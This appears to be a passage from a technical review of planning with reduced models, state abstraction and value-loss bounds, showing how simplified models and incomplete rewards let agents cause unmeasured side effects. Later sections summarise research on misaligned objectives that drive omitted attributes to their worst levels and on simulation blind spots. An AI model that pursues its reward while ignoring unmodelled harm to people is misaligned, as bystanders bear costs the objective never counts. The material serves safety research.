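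On the exploding blocks, a model with three exceptions succeeded in 252 of 500 attempts. The two versions of FF-Replan succeeded in 187 and 200.

The main benefit of planning for a slide is that the robot has an action ready when it slides. Pineda and Zilberstein's planner computes the next plan while the agent carries out an action from the old one, so the agent doesn't have to stop if planning takes no longer than the action. In their 2014 race experiments, a planner with no exceptions had no action ready after an unplanned outcome, so they made the car stop while it replanned and counted the time lost. Once they counted planning time as well, the single-exception models beat both determinization and the full model. Stopping on a track only wastes time, but a robot that stopped to replan in the street would be in traffic.

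Even so, a plan that allows for one exception can take too many risks. With the costs from before, including 15 for a slide, suppose that a sliding robot still completes its step. Under the full model, the robot goes slowly for all 10 steps. Under the single-exception model, it goes fast for the first eight steps and slowly for the last two. This is because the single-exception model assumes the robot can't slide again once it has slid, so an early slide appears to make the rest of the trip safe. This false benefit is larger at the start of the trip, when more steps remain. If a slide costs 50, the effect is too small to change the plan, and the robot goes slowly throughout.

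### Hindsight optimization and Robust FF

Other researchers kept the fast classical planner but ran it many times. Hindsight optimization samples many futures, fixing in advance how every chance event will turn out, and solves each one as a problem without uncertainty. Yoon and colleagues suggested choosing the first action that comes up most often. On the pavement, this would still go wrong. Going fast on the first step causes no slide in about nine futures out of ten, so this method would choose to go fast. The later planner FF-Hindsight instead combines the costs of the sampled futures. This does better here because the rare futures with a slide count in proportion to their high cost.

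Robust FF, the planner of Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter, won the 2008 competition. It starts with a plan from a determinized model, finds states that the agent might reach but the plan doesn't cover, and plans from those too. It repeats this until the chance of leaving the covered states falls below a threshold, which Pineda and Zilberstein set to 0.2 in their tests. With that threshold, a robot going fast would get a plan for being in the street, because its chance of sliding is 65%. The extra plan would help it get out of the street but would not make it slow down. A robot going slowly has only an 18% chance of sliding, so the planner could stop without preparing it for the street at all, because the threshold doesn't take account of how bad an outcome would be.

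Researchers continue to build on determinization. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, ’t Mannetje (2025) used an existing deterministic planner to find robust plans for a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban in which moves are uncertain. In *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees*, Schmalz argues that current replanners are fast but cannot guarantee an optimal solution or even that the goal will be reached. He proposes a planner called CoGNeRe, which uses techniques from operations research to restore these guarantees. A guarantee of reaching the goal would rule out the dead ends in the tireworld, but it would not keep the robot out of the street, since a robot that slides and climbs back still reaches the goal. To keep the robot out of the street, the planner needs the slide in its model, at least on the stretches of pavement where sliding is dangerous.

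## Can a planner keep the detail only where it is needed?

A robot crossing a town spends much of its trip away from streets, where a slide would do no harm. A planner could use a fast one-outcome model on those stretches and keep the full model for the pavement next to traffic. In *Planning Using a Portfolio of Reduced Models*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy (2018) proposed mixing levels of detail in this way to get better plans without giving up the speed of a reduced model. In their example, a simple model may be enough while a robot crosses the uncluttered part of a building, but a narrow corridor may require the full one. The following year, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein applied the idea to side effects in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*.

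### Which states count

The study also gives a formal version of its definition of a side effect, which is replanning in an unsafe state that the reduced model left out. Let $\theta(s,a)$ be the set of states that action $a$ can lead to from state $s$ in the full model, and $\theta'(s,a)$ the subset that the reduced model $M'$ keeps. The reduced model scales up the probabilities of the remaining outcomes so that they add up to 1. A person also marks the states where it is unsafe for the agent to stop and plan, written $D(s')=\text{true}$. The side effects of the reduced model are then the set

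$$NSE(M')=\{s' \mid T(s,a,s')>0 \,\wedge\, D(s')=\text{true} \,\wedge\, s'\notin\theta'(s,a)\}$$

For the sliding robot and the most-likely-outcome model, the set contains the positions in the street. With the full model, the set is empty because $\theta'$ and $\theta$ are the same.

The function $T$ in this definition is the transition function of the full model, which may not match the real world. In the rug room, every push has exactly one outcome, so a one-outcome model is the same as the full model and the set is empty, even though the robot dirties the rug on every trip. The definition covers side effects caused by simplifying the full model, but not harm to features the designer never modeled, which Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein later studied under the same name.

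### Choosing the detail state by state

In the study, an outcome selection principle is a rule for choosing which outcomes of an action to keep, such as only the most likely one or all of them. Most reduced models apply one rule everywhere. A portfolio is a set of several rules, and a function called the model selector assigns one of them to each action in each state. The simplest useful case is the 0/1 reduced model, in which the selector keeps either one outcome of an action or all of them.

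The planner needs the full model in the states just before a risky one. The robot slides into the street because of an action it takes on the pavement. If the model of that action omits the slide, the planner finds no way into the street and never plans for it, however detailed the model of the street is. Detail in the earlier states also affects decisions further back. Suppose the full model applies on a patch of ice ahead. The planner calculates a high expected cost for being on the ice and can choose another route several steps earlier, where its model still has only one outcome per action. This works only if the simple model includes the step onto the ice. If the robot would reach the ice only through an unlikely skid that the simple model omits, the planner has no reason to turn off early.

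Finding the best assignment of detail is harder than solving the reduced model. The rug room has 10 states and 4 actions, which make 40 state-action pairs. Assigning one of two rules to each pair gives $2^{40}$ possible assignments, or over a trillion. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein considered penalizing the agent for replanning in risky states, but rejected this because the penalty helps only in a search through all the possible reduced models.

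They use an approximation instead. The designer supplies features that identify the risky states. A program then creates small sample problems by taking random walks of limited length through the large problem, solves them, and calculates the probability of reaching a risky state. In the experiments, the planner used the full model in any state where the estimated probability of reaching a risky state, based on 30 samples, was 0.25 or more. In every other state, it used only the most likely outcome.

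The sliding robot shows how much depends on that threshold. Suppose the costs and slide probabilities are the same as before, with a cost of 15 for a slide, and the program estimates risk at high speed and looks ahead to the end of the trip. The chance of at least one slide is $1-0.9^3\approx 0.27$ with three steps left and 0.19 with two. On a 10-step trip, the planner therefore uses the full model and goes slowly for the first eight steps, then uses the simple model and goes fast for the last two. It slides without a plan 0.2 times per trip on average, compared with once if it used the simple model throughout. If the program looked only one step ahead, its estimate would always be 0.1 and the planner would never use the full model.

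The threshold is also the same for every risky state, because $D$ is either true or false. A 20% chance of stopping falls below it both in a quiet driveway and on a motorway.

According to the study, if some policy reaches the goal with certainty, some 0/1 model also guarantees reaching it. This guarantee is weak because the full model, which keeps every outcome everywhere, is itself a 0/1 model. The guarantee also doesn't cover the 0/1 model that the sampling method produces.

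### Tests on charging, racing and sailing

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein compared three models in simulation: one with only the most likely outcome of each action, one with two outcomes for every action, and the 0/1 model. They averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and execution, and included the time spent replanning.

In the charging domain, an electric car parked for up to eight hours can buy electricity from the grid or sell it back, and must have enough charge when its owner leaves. The researchers picked 25 representative cases from four months of charging records at an American university campus and lengthened the parking times to match a car left at work. In each half-hour step, the owner may announce a departure time, with a probability of 0.2 between four and six hours after parking and 0.05 otherwise. The most likely outcome at every step is that the owner announces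 nothing, so a planner that keeps only this outcome plans for the full stay. If it delays charging until electricity is cheap, the car can be nearly empty when the owner leaves early.

In the racetrack domain, the car slips with a probability of 0.1, and its acceleration changes at random by one unit with a probability of 0.2. In the sailing domain, the boat moves as planned, but the wind changes direction at random. Each of these two domains had six problems, and the charging problem had four versions with different reward functions. The table gives the range of results in each domain. Extra cost is relative to the best policy, and time saved is relative to planning with the full model.

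| Domain | Model | Average side effects | Extra cost | Planning time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | Most likely outcome | 11.88–19.90 | 28–39% | 31–56% |
| | Two outcomes | 6.60–12.09 | 27–48% | 16–29% |
| | 0/1 | 0 | 5–11% | 21–46% |
| Racetrack | Most likely outcome | 20.80–28.00 | 9–58% | 93.8–99.9% |
| | Two outcomes | 0–16.30 | 6–30% | 34.2–99.5% |
| | 0/1 | 0–17.00 | 0.3–17% | 92.1–99.7% |
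| Sailing | Most likely outcome | 9.59–52.90 | 39–88% | 75.9–99.8% |
| | Two outcomes | 11.61–33.15 | 13–80% | 39.6–90.4% |
| | 0/1 | 0–13.25 | 2–7% | 71.7–96.7% |

In the first charging case, planning with only the most likely outcome led to an average of 12.91 side effects, compared with 7.16 for two outcomes and 0 for the 0/1 model. The 0/1 model had the fewest side effects in 13 of the 16 problems and tied with the two-outcome model in another. It was sometimes also faster to plan with than the most likely outcome alone. On the largest sailing problem with the goal in the middle, the 0/1 model saved 97% of the planning time and the most-likely-outcome model saved 93%, probably because an agent that meets fewer surprises has to replan less often.

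The 0/1 model had more side effects than the two-outcome model on two racetracks. The difference was tiny on one (0.20 against 0) but larger on Ring-5 (17.00 against 11.58). The study doesn't explain this, but a likely reason is that the 0/1 model keeps only one outcome in every state below the threshold, while the two-outcome model keeps two everywhere. On Ring-5, the 0/1 model's plan still added less cost (17% instead of 30%). On Ring-6, the two models had almost the same number of side effects, and the two-outcome plan had a slightly lower cost.

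Adding detail everywhere is not reliable either. On both mid-sized sailing problems, models with two outcomes caused more side effects than models with one. With the goal in the middle, the average rose from 9.59 to 33.15, compared with 1.11 for the 0/1 model. The results depend on which outcomes the model includes, and the second outcome that the researchers' rule selected was often not the dangerous one.

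The results are better evidence about the method's speed than about harm to people. On the racetrack, the features that marked a state as risky included whether the car's next position was a wall or a pothole, and whether the car was moving away from the goal. The sailing features were similar. In the charging domain, the risky states were ones from which the car could no longer reach the owner's required charge, and the model already gave them a large penalty. These are mostly signs that the task is going badly, so it is unsurprising that a model with fewer side effects also produced more efficient plans. A test with a pedestrian in the way, where the safest plan is not the most efficient, would have been harder.

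### Charging for ignored outcomes

The 2018 paper also proposed a way to account for ignored outcomes without adding them back into the model. The technique, called cost adjustment, replaces the cost of each action in the reduced model with

$$C'(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\sum_{s'\in\theta'(s,a)}T'(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total cost, under the full model, of taking action $a$ and then following the best policy. The formula subtracts the expected cost of continuing after the outcomes that the reduced model keeps. The result is the action's own cost plus an added cost for what the reduced model ignores.

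For the sliding robot, the reduced model keeps only the next position on the pavement. Subtracting the value of that position from $Q^*$ leaves the full model's expected cost for the step, which is 2.5 at high speed and 2.3 at low speed. With these adjusted costs, the planner goes slowly all the way, even though its model doesn't include slides. Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that adjusted costs lead to the best choice of action whenever the goal is still reachable in the reduced model.

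The formula can produce negative costs if the reduced model keeps a bad outcome and ignores a good one. If the robot's model kept only the slide, a fast step would have an adjusted cost of 2.5 − 15 = −12.5. In a problem with loops, a planner could then lower its total cost indefinitely by repeating a loop.

A more basic difficulty is that computing $Q^*$ and $V^*$ requires solving the full problem, which the reduced model is supposed to avoid. The 2018 paper therefore estimates the adjusted costs from a few features of the state, using small sample problems that the planner can solve exactly. On most of the sailing problems, combining these estimates with the 0/1 model gave nearly optimal costs and kept the speed gains.

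Cost adjustment changes what the robot does, but it doesn't prepare the robot for a slide. On its slow trip of 10 steps, the robot still slides 0.2 times on average, each time without a plan. The 2019 study's measure counts only unplanned slides, so this robot scores the same as the 0/1 robot in the earlier example. But the 0/1 robot goes fast for the last two steps and slides 0.36 times per trip when planned slides are included, nearly twice as often.

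### A limit on the whole trip

Another approach, chance-constrained planning, sets an upper limit on the probability of a bad event over the whole trip. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (August 2026) combines a variant of this with a planner that ignores chance. In the paper, a robot moves between shelves and sometimes slips into the cell to its left or right. Slipping into a shelf causes a bump, and entering a cell with a moving obstacle puts the robot in a crash state with a known penalty. The variant with a limit on risk uses the negative logarithm of probabilities as a cost, as Little and Thiébaux considered doing for determinization.

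The logarithm turns a limit on the whole trip into a budget that the steps use up one by one. For the sliding robot, a limit of 25% gives a budget of $-\ln 0.75\approx 0.288$. Each slow step uses 0.020 of it and each fast step 0.105. Ten slow steps use 0.202, which leaves just enough to replace one of them with a fast step. Unlike the 0/1 threshold, the limit applies to the whole trip, so small risks in individual states cannot add up unnoticed, but a person still has to choose the limit.

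### What people must supply

The 0/1 model needs a full model, both for the states that get all their outcomes and for the sample problems. It therefore suits designers whose accurate model is too slow to solve, but does not help those whose model lacks the dangerous outcome. *Adaptive Modeling for Risk-Aware Decision Making* (Saisubramanian, 2019), the outline of a doctoral thesis, describes a risk-aware model as one that fully accounts for "a known set of risks".

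Someone also has to supply the features that identify risky states. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest, as future work, that a program could learn them from samples or human demonstrations, and that a classifier could separate harmful side effects from harmless ones. A robot that learned from demonstrations might notice that people never stop in the road, but it could act on this only if its state included whether it was in the road.

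The 2019 study also did not test the method on a physical robot. The pair presented another paper, *Adaptive Outcome Selection for Planning with Reduced Models*, that year at IROS, a robotics conference, according to the online bibliography page dblp's *Sandhya Saisubramanian*. On a real robot, the full model's probabilities would be estimates. If the designer put the chance of a fast slide at 2% instead of 10%, the estimated risk over a 10-step trip would be 18%, and the 0/1 planner would use the simple model for the whole trip.

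## Why does a bound on lost reward not limit harm?

A planner can also shrink its model by merging states, a technique called state abstraction. A designer can prove in advance a limit on how much reward the agent will lose by planning with merged states. But this limit covers only what the reward function measures, so an agent with a proven loss of zero can still do any amount of harm that the reward function doesn't measure.

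### Which states can a planner merge?

A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that maps each state $s$ of the full model to an abstract state $\phi(s)$. The planner computes a policy for the abstract states, and the agent takes the same action in every real state that maps to the same abstract state. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman distinguish five types of abstraction by what the merged states must have in common.

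The strictest type of abstraction, also called bisimulation, preserves the model itself. It merges two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group of states with the same probability. A looser type merges states with equal action values $Q^*(s,a)$, the quantity used in cost adjustment. An even looser type requires only that the states share a best action with the same value, and the loosest requires only that they share a best action. The remaining type requires equal action values under every policy, not just the best one.

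Suppose that the rug in the rug room covers the second and third squares of the lower row, and that a push against a wall or the bench costs 1 and leaves the box where it is. The third square of the lower row has rug on it, and the fourth square of the upper row does not. From either square, a push to the right leads to a total cost of 2, a push to the left to 4, and a blocked push to 3. Because the action values are equal, these rules allow the planner to treat the two squares as one. The same holds for the second square of the lower row and the third of the upper row.

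| Merged states must share | States left in the rug room | Is the best abstract policy always best in the full model? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and next states | 10 | Yes |
| The value of every action | 8 | Yes |
| The best action and its value | 7 | Yes |
| The best action only | 3 | No |

The last column gives the results that Walsh and colleagues report. *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* covers another kind of abstraction, which also matches up different actions. If the planner can treat "push right" in one square as equivalent to "push down" in another, it can reduce the rug room to six states, one for each distance from the goal, without losing a push.

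Merging also means that a penalty added later can't fix the problem. In the original room, any penalty $p$ above 1 on each push over the rug made the robot take the detour. After the planner merges each rug square with a bare one, the abstract model averages their costs, so with equal weights each push from a merged square costs an extra $p/2$. Both routes pass through both merged pairs, so the direct route costs 4 + $p$ and the detour 6 + $p$, and no penalty will make the robot go around. If the designer had added the penalty before the merging, the action values would have differed and the planner would have kept the squares apart.

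### How much reward can merging cost?

Two states in a real problem rarely have exactly equal values, so planners merge states that are merely similar. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved how much this can cost. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so that no policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, and let merged states differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in whatever quantity the abstraction compares. If $\pi_A$ is the best policy for the abstract model, its value loss in any state is at most

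$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi_A}(s)\le 2\varepsilon\eta,$$

where the constant $\eta$ depends on the type of abstraction. For similar action values and for similar models, with $|S|$ the number of states in the full model, it is

$$\eta_{Q^*}=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \eta_{\text{model}}=\frac{1+\gamma(|S|-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

They prove similar bounds for abstractions that compare the proportions between action values instead of their sizes.

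When merged states have similar action values, averaging those values in the abstract model introduces an error of at most $\varepsilon$ at each time step. Discounting makes later errors count for less, so the abstract action values are within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones.

Suppose the agent takes the action $a_A$ that looks best in the abstract model, while the truly best action is $a^*$. In the abstract model $a_A$ scores at least as well as $a^*$, and each score is within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true value. The true value of $a_A$ is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below that of $a^*$. The agent can lose this much at every step, and summing the discounted losses divides by $1-\gamma$ again, giving a total loss of at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

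The bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.95, a policy can earn at most 20. The bound for similar action values reaches 20 at $\varepsilon=0.025$, so it is uninformative for any larger $\varepsilon$. For similar models with 100 states, the bound becomes uninformative at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.000013.

In practice the losses can be much smaller. In a grid called Upworld, where the reward lies along the top edge, Abel and colleagues merged all the squares in each row, which cut 40 states to 10 and lost no value. In a taxi problem with 626 states, the agent lost nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached about 0.025. Its performance then fell sharply because the abstract model no longer contained what the agent needed to finish a trip. They built each abstraction by solving the full problem first, so the tests measure how far a model can shrink but not how much planning time this would save.

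### The simulation lemma

A planner can also lose reward because its transition probabilities are wrong. The simulation lemma, a standard result from research on learning agents, bounds the error that this causes. Suppose that the model's rewards are off by at most $\varepsilon_R$. Suppose also that, in every state, the absolute errors in its next-state probabilities add up to at most $\varepsilon_T$. The value that the model predicts for any policy $\pi$ then differs from its true value by at most

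$$\big|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)\big|\le\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets the model go wrong by $\varepsilon_T$ afresh at every step, until the errors add up to more than the whole probability. By tracking how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap, they derive the smallest bound that holds in all cases:

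$$\big|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)\big|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}.$$

The policy that is best in the model has a value loss of at most twice this error, because the model may overestimate that policy's value by up to the error and underestimate the value of the policy that is best in reality by as much.

The sliding robot's one-outcome model leaves out the 10% chance of a slide at high speed, so the probabilities of sliding and of staying on the pavement are each off by 0.1 and $\varepsilon_T$ is 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.95 and exact rewards, the original lemma allows an error of 38, although no policy can earn more than 20. The tighter bound allows an error of about 13.1, and doubling it gives a possible value loss of 26.2, which is also more than the maximum, so neither version guarantees anything about a planner that ignores this 10% risk.

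A model can also be badly wrong about the world and still lose no reward. The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) measure the error differently, by how much the two models disagree about an action's cost plus the expected value of the states it leads to. Suppose the rug room's state includes whether the rug is clean, the model wrongly predicts that it stays clean, and the costs don't depend on dirt. The model is completely wrong about the rug, so $\varepsilon_T$ takes its largest possible value, 2. But the planner assigns the same value to a clean rug and a dirty one, so the two models agree by the notes' measure and the bound on value loss is zero.

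### Zero loss with unlimited harm

This can be stated in general. Let a state be a pair $(x,f)$, where $x$ contains everything that matters to the task and $f$ is another feature. Suppose that neither the reward nor the way $x$ changes depends on $f$:

$$R\big((x,f),a\big)=R(x,a),\qquad \sum_{f'}T\big((x,f),a,(x',f')\big)=T(x,a,x').$$

Dropping $f$ then costs nothing. To see this, run value iteration on the full model, starting from a value of 0 everywhere. At the start, the values do not depend on $f$. If they do not depend on $f$ after some round, the next round computes

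$$\max_a\Big[R(x,a)+\gamma\sum_{x'}T(x,a,x')\,V(x')\Big],$$

which does not contain $f$ either. The final values and the best actions are therefore the same for every $f$. Merging all states that share an $x$ satisfies even the strictest of the rules, bisimulation, so $\varepsilon=0$ and the value loss is 0.

The reward may also leave out a harm $h(x,f,a)$, between 0 and $K$ per step. The total discounted harm of any policy is at most $K/(1-\gamma)$, and the policy that is best for the task can reach this maximum. For example, a pump might have a loud setting that earns 1 per step and a quiet one that earns 0.99, while $f$ records whether anyone lives next door. If someone does, the loud setting does harm of $K = 10$ per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, a planner without $f$ chooses the loud setting and earns 20, the maximum reward. If the house is occupied, the total harm is 10/0.05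 = 200, also the maximum. Running the pump quietly would have reduced the reward by only 0.2.

The same result holds in the rug room without discounting. The robot's route takes 4 pushes, the fewest possible, so its value loss is 0. Two of those pushes cross the rug. If each does harm of 10, the total harm is 20. If the rug is an heirloom and each does harm of 1,000, the total harm is 2,000 and the value loss is still 0. The harm can take any value because nothing in the proof depends on it.

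The designer should have included the harm in the reward from the start, and the bound would then have covered it. The pump's reward would have depended on $f$, and an abstraction with a small $\varepsilon$ could not have merged an occupied house with an empty one. The theorem is sound, but it bounds only the loss in the reward function the designer specifies.

The field's vocabulary makes it easy to miss that a bound on lost reward does not limit harm. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* sets out conditions for "safe state abstraction", under which an agent may drop variables that are irrelevant to a subtask. For a taxi driving to a given spot, only the taxi's position and the target are relevant. A model with only these variables cannot distinguish an empty taxi from one with a passenger who would be hurt by hard braking. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block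 MDPs* (2020) describes a learning method that separates the part of the state that causes reward from "everything else". Abel (2019), in *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, says a useful abstraction should speed up decisions, be easy to construct and preserve the quality of solutions, where "quality" means value.

Methods that make learning agents more cautious often have the same limit. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) notes that safe exploration techniques help an agent avoid accidents that lower its own reward, such as getting trapped, but do not discourage damage that the reward function does not penalize.

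### What an abstraction would have to preserve

To get a bound on harm, the designer has to treat harm as a second reward function and require merged states to be similar in that as well. Suppose that merged states differ in harm by at most $\varepsilon_h$ per step, and in their probabilities of reaching the other groups by at most $\varepsilon_T$ in total. The argument behind the simulation lemma then applies to harm, and the abstract model's prediction of a policy's total harm is off by at most

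$$\frac{\varepsilon_h}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma K\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In the pump example, merging the occupied house with the empty one makes $\varepsilon_h$ equal to 10, so the possible error is 200, which is the whole range. The planner has to keep $f$ to do better.

An accurate prediction of harm reduces the harm only if the planner uses it, for example by solving a constrained MDP. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes this as an MDP with a second function for costs and a threshold that the expected total cost should not exceed. In these terms, the pump has reward value 20 and cost value 200 at the loud setting, and any threshold below 200 would force it to run quietly at least part of the time.

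Merging states with equal optimal action values preserves the value of the best unconstrained policy, but a constraint on harm may force the agent to use a different policy. The designer therefore needs an abstraction that is accurate for every policy, such as a bisimulation defined on both reward and harm.

Some researchers have built abstractions around safety. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs a small model of the environment that keeps only approximate safety information. Every unsafe state the agent has explored must map to an unsafe abstract state. This rule is cautious, since some safe states may also be labeled unsafe. In the rug room, labeling the merged squares as unsafe would rule out both routes, so the abstraction would also have to separate rug from bare floor. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational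 Abstraction* (2021) defines a value for events such as reaching a set of failure states, separate from the usual return. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), each state has a list of safety costs, such as one for each obstacle to avoid.

All three need someone to specify which states are unsafe, so they work only for harms the designer knows about. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) still uses the standard definition of bisimulation, which depends only on the reward and the distribution over next states.

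*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) keeps the variables that the agent can control and those that influence them, and drops the rest, so it does not depend on listing harms. If an agent can dirty a rug, this abstraction would keep the rug's cleanliness and the floor surface that affects it, even if the task involved neither. It could still drop the fact that the pump has a neighbor if the state contained no variable for the neighbor's sleep, because the pump does not control who lives next door. The paper acknowledges that an agent able to solve every possible task could not omit any variable. The designer would also still have to assign a penalty to the harm.

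### Accidental and driven harm

A policy with zero value loss may still do harm, either by coincidence or because the search for reward pushes toward the harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes the second possibility. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that covers only some of them. Raising any attribute uses up a shared resource, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The paper proves that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level in that state. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resource to raise one that the objective covers.

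Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four scores may add up to at most 100. Suppose the scores start at 2, 4, 6 and 6, a total of 18, and cannot fall below 0. If the objective covers only revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.1 on each of them and 0 on diversity and well-being. The total falls to about 14.1, while the best possible total is 20. In their own simulation, the total first rises and then falls as optimization continues.

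A second theorem gives conditions under which the outcome can become arbitrarily bad. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns are a typical cause, because each further gain in revenue is worth less while the loss of well-being keeps growing. The theorem does not apply if the attributes are perfect substitutes to people and use up the resource at the same rate, because an efficient robot could then trade one for another indefinitely without making anyone worse off.

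Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to prevent the decline. If the robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting level, any gain on its objective is a real gain, but the robot has to know what all the omitted attributes are. If it wastes no resources and its objective covers what people currently care about most, small changes from the starting state are improvements, and a person can revise the objective before the robot moves too far. If the robot might waste resources, the strategy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately.

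The rug room only partly fits this model. With the rug in the lower row, the fastest route dirties it, and the robot takes that route. With the rug in the upper row, the fastest route avoids it, so the robot leaves the rug clean even though it has no reason to. The harm is also limited, because a better planner would find the same four-push route and dirty the rug no further.

Suppose the robot could wipe the box before each push over the rug, losing 1 unit of reward per wipe. It would not do so in any room, because wiping takes time and earns no reward. A designer therefore needs to know whether avoiding the harm reduces reward in every layout or only in some. If it does so in every layout, the planner will cause the harm whenever it can, and testing in a few more rooms will not help.

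In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend the worry about driven harm to very capable agents with a fixed objective that scores outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, the objective would have to contain an impractical amount of information about people's preferences to be safe. The agent can reach only a few of the outcomes that the designer might have approved, so the designer would have to specify a huge number of alternatives. Under the same conditions, random behavior is safe, and limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount can produce better results than either random behavior or full capability. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, and they relax this assumption only in a special case.

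Their claim that harm comes from competence does not hold for the rug. Suppose the robot pushes the box in a random direction each time until the box reaches the goal. From each square, two of the four pushes move the box, so it wanders back and forth around the loop formed by the two rows. At the start, the rug is one push away in one direction and the goal is six pushes away in the other, so the box reaches the goal without touching the rug only one time in seven. This less capable robot would take much longer and would still usually dirty the rug.

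## What does an agent trained in simulation fail to see?

Some agents learn what to do through reinforcement learning instead of computing a plan from a written model. They try actions and gradually come to prefer those that earn the most reward. Learning this way on a real road, for example, is slow and dangerous, so engineers often train such agents in a simulator first. The simulator then takes the place of the planning model, and the agents learn nothing in training about whatever the simulator leaves out.

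*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving simulator without ambulances or fire engines. A car trained in it has no feature for emergency vehicles, so on a real road it treats an ambulance like any other large white vehicle and keeps driving when it should pull over. More training in the simulator cannot help, because both vehicles have the same description and a policy gives only one action for each description. The car may still reach its destination on time while delaying the patient in the ambulance.

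Many safety methods slow an agent down when it is uncertain, but they do not solve this problem either, because the car has handled large white vehicles thousands of times and is confident.

### The definition of a blind spot

Let $A(s,a)$ be 1 if action $a$ is unacceptable in the real state $s$, and 0 if it is acceptable. Each real state corresponds to one state as the agent sees it, $o$, and the policy learned in the simulator, $\pi_{\text{sim}}$, picks an action for $o$. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call $o$ a blind spot, written $B(o)=1$, if

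$$\exists\, s_{\text{real}}\mapsto o \ \text{ such that }\ A\big(s_{\text{real}},\pi_{\text{sim}}(o)\big)=1.$$

An observation $o$ is a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real state that looks like $o$ to the agent. Blind spots therefore depend on the agent's policy as well as on the missing feature. A car that cannot recognize ambulances has no blind spot in an empty car park. Frequency doesn't matter, so $o$ is a blind spot even if the action is wrong only once in a million times.

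*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of systems that learn to predict their surroundings, uses the term state aliasing for situations that a system cannot tell apart. It lists three causes: the observation may not contain enough information, the model may discard a critical feature, or the model may fail to combine the present observation with earlier ones. The review adds that not every ambiguity has been shown to matter for safety, and the definition of a blind spot accordingly requires an unacceptable action.

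The definition requires only one unacceptable case, so a single unacceptable label proves that $o$ is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable labels proves that it is safe. Suppose that one in 100 of the large white vehicles the car meets is an ambulance. The chance that 100 encounters all receive acceptable labels is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The car would need about 300 encounters for a 95% chance of meeting at least one ambulance.

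### Demonstrations and corrections

The labels come from an expert, called an oracle, who can see the real state. The oracle could be a person or another machine with different sensors. For example, a camera can detect color, but a laser scanner cannot.

In corrections, the agent acts while the expert watches. If the agent is about to do something unacceptable, the expert stops it and gives it a different action. An action is labeled unacceptable if the expert interrupts it and acceptable otherwise. These labels apply directly to the agent's own actions, but they are biased because the expert steers the agent away from danger. The agent never collects labels from the states it would have reached without the interruption.

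In demonstrations, the expert performs the task and the agent compares each action with the one it would have taken. If the two differ, the agent's action is labeled unacceptable, although this may be a false alarm because both actions can be fine. Demonstrations cover only the states that the expert visits, so a driver who always pulls over early never shows what happens when an ambulance is close behind.

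The expert can remove the false alarms by reviewing the differences and judging which of the agent's actions were unacceptable. But the reviewed demonstrations still cover only the states the expert visited.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also collected labels in randomly chosen states, either by judging the agent's action or by comparing it with the expert's. People would not naturally give feedback this way, but the choice of states is unbiased, so these labels show how much the other methods lose through bias.

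*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of robotics, notes that people find it hard to say what a robot should have done in a state they are not controlling. This is a reason to use corrections, in which a person takes over when something goes wrong. But someone has to watch constantly, and real people react late, so the agent may connect an interruption with the wrong action.

### From labels to a request for help

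One state as the agent sees it may receive both kinds of label, some of them wrong. Ramakrishnan and colleagues combine them with an algorithm that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for estimating how often observers make mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the share of states that are blind spots, $u$ the share of unacceptable labels in blind spots, and $v$ their share in safe states. If a state has $n_A$ acceptable and $n_U$ unacceptable labels, the probability that it is a blind spot is

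$$\frac{\alpha\,u^{n_U}(1-u)^{n_A}}{\alpha\,u^{n_U}(1-u)^{n_A}+(1-\alpha)\,v^{n_U}(1-v)^{n_A}}.$$

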